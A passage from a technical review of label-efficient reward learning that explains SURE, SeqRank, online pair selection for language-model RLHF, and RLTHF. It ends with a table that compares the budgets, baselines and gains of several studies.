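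### Choosing which steps to rate

Propagation tries to get more out of the ratings a project happens to have. Active choice tries to collect better ratings in the first place. Zhang and colleagues, who developed SURE, start from a bound on how far the learned policy falls short of the best one:

shortfall ≤ D + (2α/(1 − γ)) × √(average σ²).

D depends only on the recorded behaviour, so no rating can reduce it. The other term depends on σ, the reward model's uncertainty about a step, averaged over the steps that the best policy would take. The factor α sets how large an error that uncertainty implies. Ratings therefore help most on steps that the model is uncertain about and a good policy is likely to take.

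Nobody knows in advance where the best policy would go, so SURE uses the current policy as a guide. It takes the recorded steps with the highest estimated value as temporary targets. It then estimates which other steps lead to them, using successor features, which summarise the situations that the policy is expected to visit after a given step. Each unrated step gets the score

ρ × σ²/(1 + σ²),

where ρ is high if the step tends to lead to the targets. To allow for bad value estimates, ρ also includes a share for how often the step's situation occurs in the recordings.

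Suppose there are three unrated steps:

| Step | ρ | σ² | Score |
|---|---:|---:|---:|
| Familiar step on the way to the box | 0.010 | 0.1 | 0.0009 |
| Unfamiliar step far from the box | 0.001 | 0.9 | 0.0005 |
| Less familiar step on the way to the box | 0.006 | 0.6 | 0.0023 |

SURE selects the last one for rating. Using ρ alone would select the familiar step, and using uncertainty alone would select the one far from the box.

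After each rating, SURE fits a reward model and uses it to estimate all the missing rewards. It subtracts an allowance for uncertainty from each estimate and sets negative results to zero, so steps unlike any rated step get little reward. The method assumes that similar steps have similar rewards.

In the mazes and on the cheetah, the best rival method needed 1.6 to 4.3 times as many ratings as SURE to reach 95% of the full return. That rival was IDRL in the mazes and selection by uncertainty alone on the cheetah. Each result is an average over 50 runs. With two other offline algorithms, random selection needed 4.4 to 13.7 times as many ratings as SURE to reach 90%.

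Methods can save many more ratings when the reward has a simple structure. In an artificial world with 48 states, each reward was a weighted sum of eight features, and all the methods were given the features but not the weights. SURE reached 95% of the full return with 12 ratings, while random choice needed 132.

The experiments used true rewards as ratings, so the ratings contained no errors. As described, SURE retrains the reward model and the policy after every rating, so a person would have to wait between ratings. Collecting ratings in batches would mean fewer waits but would probably reduce the saving. SURE also picks isolated steps from millions, so a rater may need to watch what came before each one.

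### Several comparisons from one answer

*Sequential Preference Ranking for Efficient Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (Hwang, Lee and colleagues, 2023) introduces SeqRank, a method that infers extra comparisons from the ones people make. If a person prefers clip A to B and B to C, SeqRank assumes they also prefer A to C. One version compares each new clip with the previous clip. The other, which worked better, compares each new clip with the best one so far.

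Suppose A beats B. If a third clip, C, then beats A, it must also be better than B, so two answers give three comparisons. If C loses to A, its order relative to B remains unknown. If the clips arrive in random order, C has a one-in-three chance of being the best, so two answers give 2⅓ comparisons on average. For N answers the average is

2(N + 1 − (1 + 1/2 + … + 1/(N + 1))).

This method gives about 16 comparisons from ten answers and 192 from 100, so the number per answer rises slowly toward two. Comparing each clip with the previous one gives about 1.39 comparisons per answer.

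Hwang and colleagues call this ratio feedback efficiency, but it doesn't measure how many answers a project saves, because the reward model would often predict the derived comparisons already. If A's predicted return is 1.5 above B's and B's is 1.5 above C's, then A's is 3 above C's, and the model is 95% sure that A would beat C.

In the better version, every question the rater sees also includes the best clip so far, so 100 answers require 101 different clips instead of 200. These differences may explain part of the gain. One could isolate the effect of the derived comparisons by training on the same answers with and without them.

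With simulated comparisons, the better version beat MRN with ordinary pairs on all 11 tasks. Hwang and colleagues report an average gain of 29.0% on the five walking, running and hopping tasks. They calculate this from average returns, so tasks with high returns count for more. A four-legged walker, whose return rose from 354 to 729, accounts for 63% of the total gain. On the six robot-arm tasks, average success rose from 66% to 82%, which they report as a 25.0% improvement.

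The simulated rater never contradicted itself, but a person might, and the rule then spreads the error to other comparisons. If the best clip so far has beaten 20 others and the rater wrongly prefers a poor new clip, SeqRank labels the poor clip as better than all 21.

Even so, SeqRank did well with people. Five participants trained the cheetah from scratch with 200 answers each, and the better version of SeqRank produced 47.7% more reward than ordinary pairs. The study's 35 participants gave SeqRank an average satisfaction score of 3.93 out of 5, compared with 2.20 for ordinary pairs. These scores suggest that comparing clips with a familiar favourite is easier, although they don't measure how much time it takes.

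Reward accuracy and policy success can improve together, although neither measure can replace the other. In a block-placing task on a real robot, with 800 comparisons, accuracy rose from 75.8% to 84.9% and success from 34.4% to 50.5%.

### Twenty thousand labels instead of 200,000

The largest recent claim about label efficiency comes from research on language models. In *Efficient Exploration at Scale*, Asghari, Chute and colleagues (2026) trained a Google DeepMind model with nine billion parameters to write better answers. With fewer than 20,000 comparisons, it matched an offline method that used 200,000.

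For each request, the model writes 16 answers, and the program picks two for comparison. It uses 100 versions of the reward model's final layers, each started from different random values, and picks the pair on which their predictions vary most. If half the versions give the first answer a 90% chance of winning and the other half give it 10%, the variance is 0.16. If every version predicts 50%, the variance is zero. The method therefore chooses pairs on which more evidence could settle a disagreement between versions, and skips pairs that all versions rate as equally good.

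The tenfold saving comes partly from how the new method chooses pairs and partly from updating the models as comparisons come in. The offline method collects all its comparisons on answers from the original model, then trains. The new method updates both the reward model and the language model after every 64 comparisons, so later comparisons use answers from the updated language model. Even when the program picked pairs at random, updating this way did much better than the offline method.

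Performance eventually collapsed with earlier methods that updated online. Asghari and colleagues prevented this by adding a small positive constant to each training signal. The constant looks like a fix for exploitation of reward errors, but the experiment doesn't establish what caused the collapse.

A larger reward model, based on Gemini 1.5 Pro and trained on real human feedback, simulated all the human choices between answers and also judged the final answers. Its choices included random variation but not the effects of fatigue or drift seen in people.

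The paper also projects that one million labels would match a billion, a saving of 1,000 times. This is an extrapolation for language-model responses, not a measured result, because the experiments used at most 200,000 training requests. Asghari and colleagues fitted the formula

win rate = 1 − 0.5(n/a)^(−b)

to each method's results, where n is the number of labels and a and b are constants, and then extended the curves.

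The projection is very sensitive to b. The saving grows from 10-fold at 20,000 labels to 1,000-fold at a million only if b for the new method is about 2.2 times b for the offline one. If the ratio were 1.8, the saving at a million labels would be about 230-fold. The paper leaves extending the method to agents, whose actions can have delayed consequences, to future work.

### Combining guessed labels with chosen ones

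Some methods already choose which labels to collect from people and generate additional labels automatically. SURF collects human comparisons where its reward models disagree and creates pseudo-labels where they are confident. SURE chooses which ratings to collect and then fills in the rest.

A method for language-model responses combines them more explicitly. Xu, Chakraborty and colleagues (2025), in *RLTHF*, start by having a language model label every comparison. A reward model learns from these labels, and the program then sorts the comparisons by how strongly the reward model agrees with each label. It treats the groups differently:

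- Where agreement is strong, it keeps the label.
- Where the reward model strongly prefers the other answer, it reverses the label.
- People check comparisons between these extremes, beginning with those the language model most likely got wrong.

The reward model then trains on the corrected set, and the process repeats. On two public collections of text comparisons, the final labels were about as accurate as full human annotation and required 6–7% of the human work.

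The method works if the language model's mistakes conflict with its correct labels. If it makes the same mistake across a whole group, the reward model learns the mistake and agrees strongly with the wrong labels, so almost none of these comparisons reach a person. Xu and colleagues ask people to check a sample of the confident labels, but the sample covers less than 0.1% of the data.

The graph methods haven't used their graphs to choose what gets rated, although the graphs can show where ratings are missing. TRAIN samples its ratings at random, and MemReward uses ratings for a fixed fifth of the questions.

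The savings from active choice and propagation may not multiply, because both save ratings partly by avoiding near-duplicates of rated steps. If active choice needs a quarter of the ratings and propagation needs a fifth, the two together won't necessarily need only a twentieth. Measuring the combined saving takes four versions of the same experiment, with steps chosen randomly or actively for rating, each with and without propagation. SURE's comparisons vary how steps are chosen but always fill in the missing rewards, so they measure only the effect of the choice.

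### Which results can be compared

The table lists each study's main result with the labels behind it. "Program" means that software generated comparisons from the true reward.

| Method and study | Source of labels | Unit | Budget | Baseline | Gain |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| TRAIN, Qu and colleagues | True reward | Step rating | 100,000–400,000 per task | Imitation and two methods that use zeros | Best on 36 of 41 robot-arm tasks |
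| Time-guided reward, Konyushkova and colleagues | True reward | Episode rating | 181–371, plus 59–101 fully labelled episodes | Imitation | Nearly matched true rewards on several tasks |
| SURE, Zhang and colleagues | True reward | Step rating | About 1,400 (cheetah) | Random choice | 9.9 times fewer for 95% of full return |
| SURF, Park and colleagues | Program | Comparison | 400 (opening a window) | PEBBLE with 2,500 | 84% fewer |
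| VOTP, Luu and colleagues | Program | Comparison | 10 per task | The same ten alone | 67.6% success against 31.0% (robot arm) |
| SeqRank, Hwang and colleagues | Program | Comparison | 1,000 (four-legged walker) | MRN with ordinary pairs | Return of 729 against 354 |
| STAR, Bai and colleagues | Program | Comparison | 100–4,000 per task | MRN | Average score of 0.941 against 0.698 |
| MemReward, Luo and colleagues | Answer keys | Question | 1,108, plus 2,217 for validation | Labelled questions only | 77.02% correct against 75.67% |
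| Online choice, Asghari and colleagues | Simulator trained on human feedback | Comparison | Under 20,000 | Offline training with 200,000 | More than 10 times fewer |
| RLTHF, Xu and colleagues | Language model, corrected by people | Comparison | 6–7% of human annotations | Full human annotation | Similar label accuracy |
| Progress marks, Abramson and colleagues | People | Progress mark | 5,104,000 | Imitation | Significantly higher success |

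The safest comparisons are within a row, where a method and its baseline share the same task and kind of label. Results are inconsistent across the SURF, SeqRank and STAR rows, even though all three use simulated comparisons on similar tasks. On a window-opening task, SURF originally needed 400 comparisons to match an agent trained on the true reward. SeqRank reached 70.7% success on the same task with 1,000 comparisons, while the agent trained on the true reward reached 99.9%. SURF itself did far worse in Muslimani and Taylor's tests than in its original tests, though with half as many comparisons. Differences in the underlying algorithm and training setup evidently matter as much as the method for saving labels.

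The return that counts as full performance also varies between papers. On the four-legged walking task, agents trained on the true reward averaged 843 in SeqRank's experiments but about 980 in Verma and colleagues' experiments. A return of 800 would be 95% of full performance by the lower figure and 82% by the higher one. The equal-budget tests of PEBBLE, SURF, MRN and STAR avoid this problem by running all four methods in one setup, so they are better evidence for ranking those methods than the separate rows of the table.
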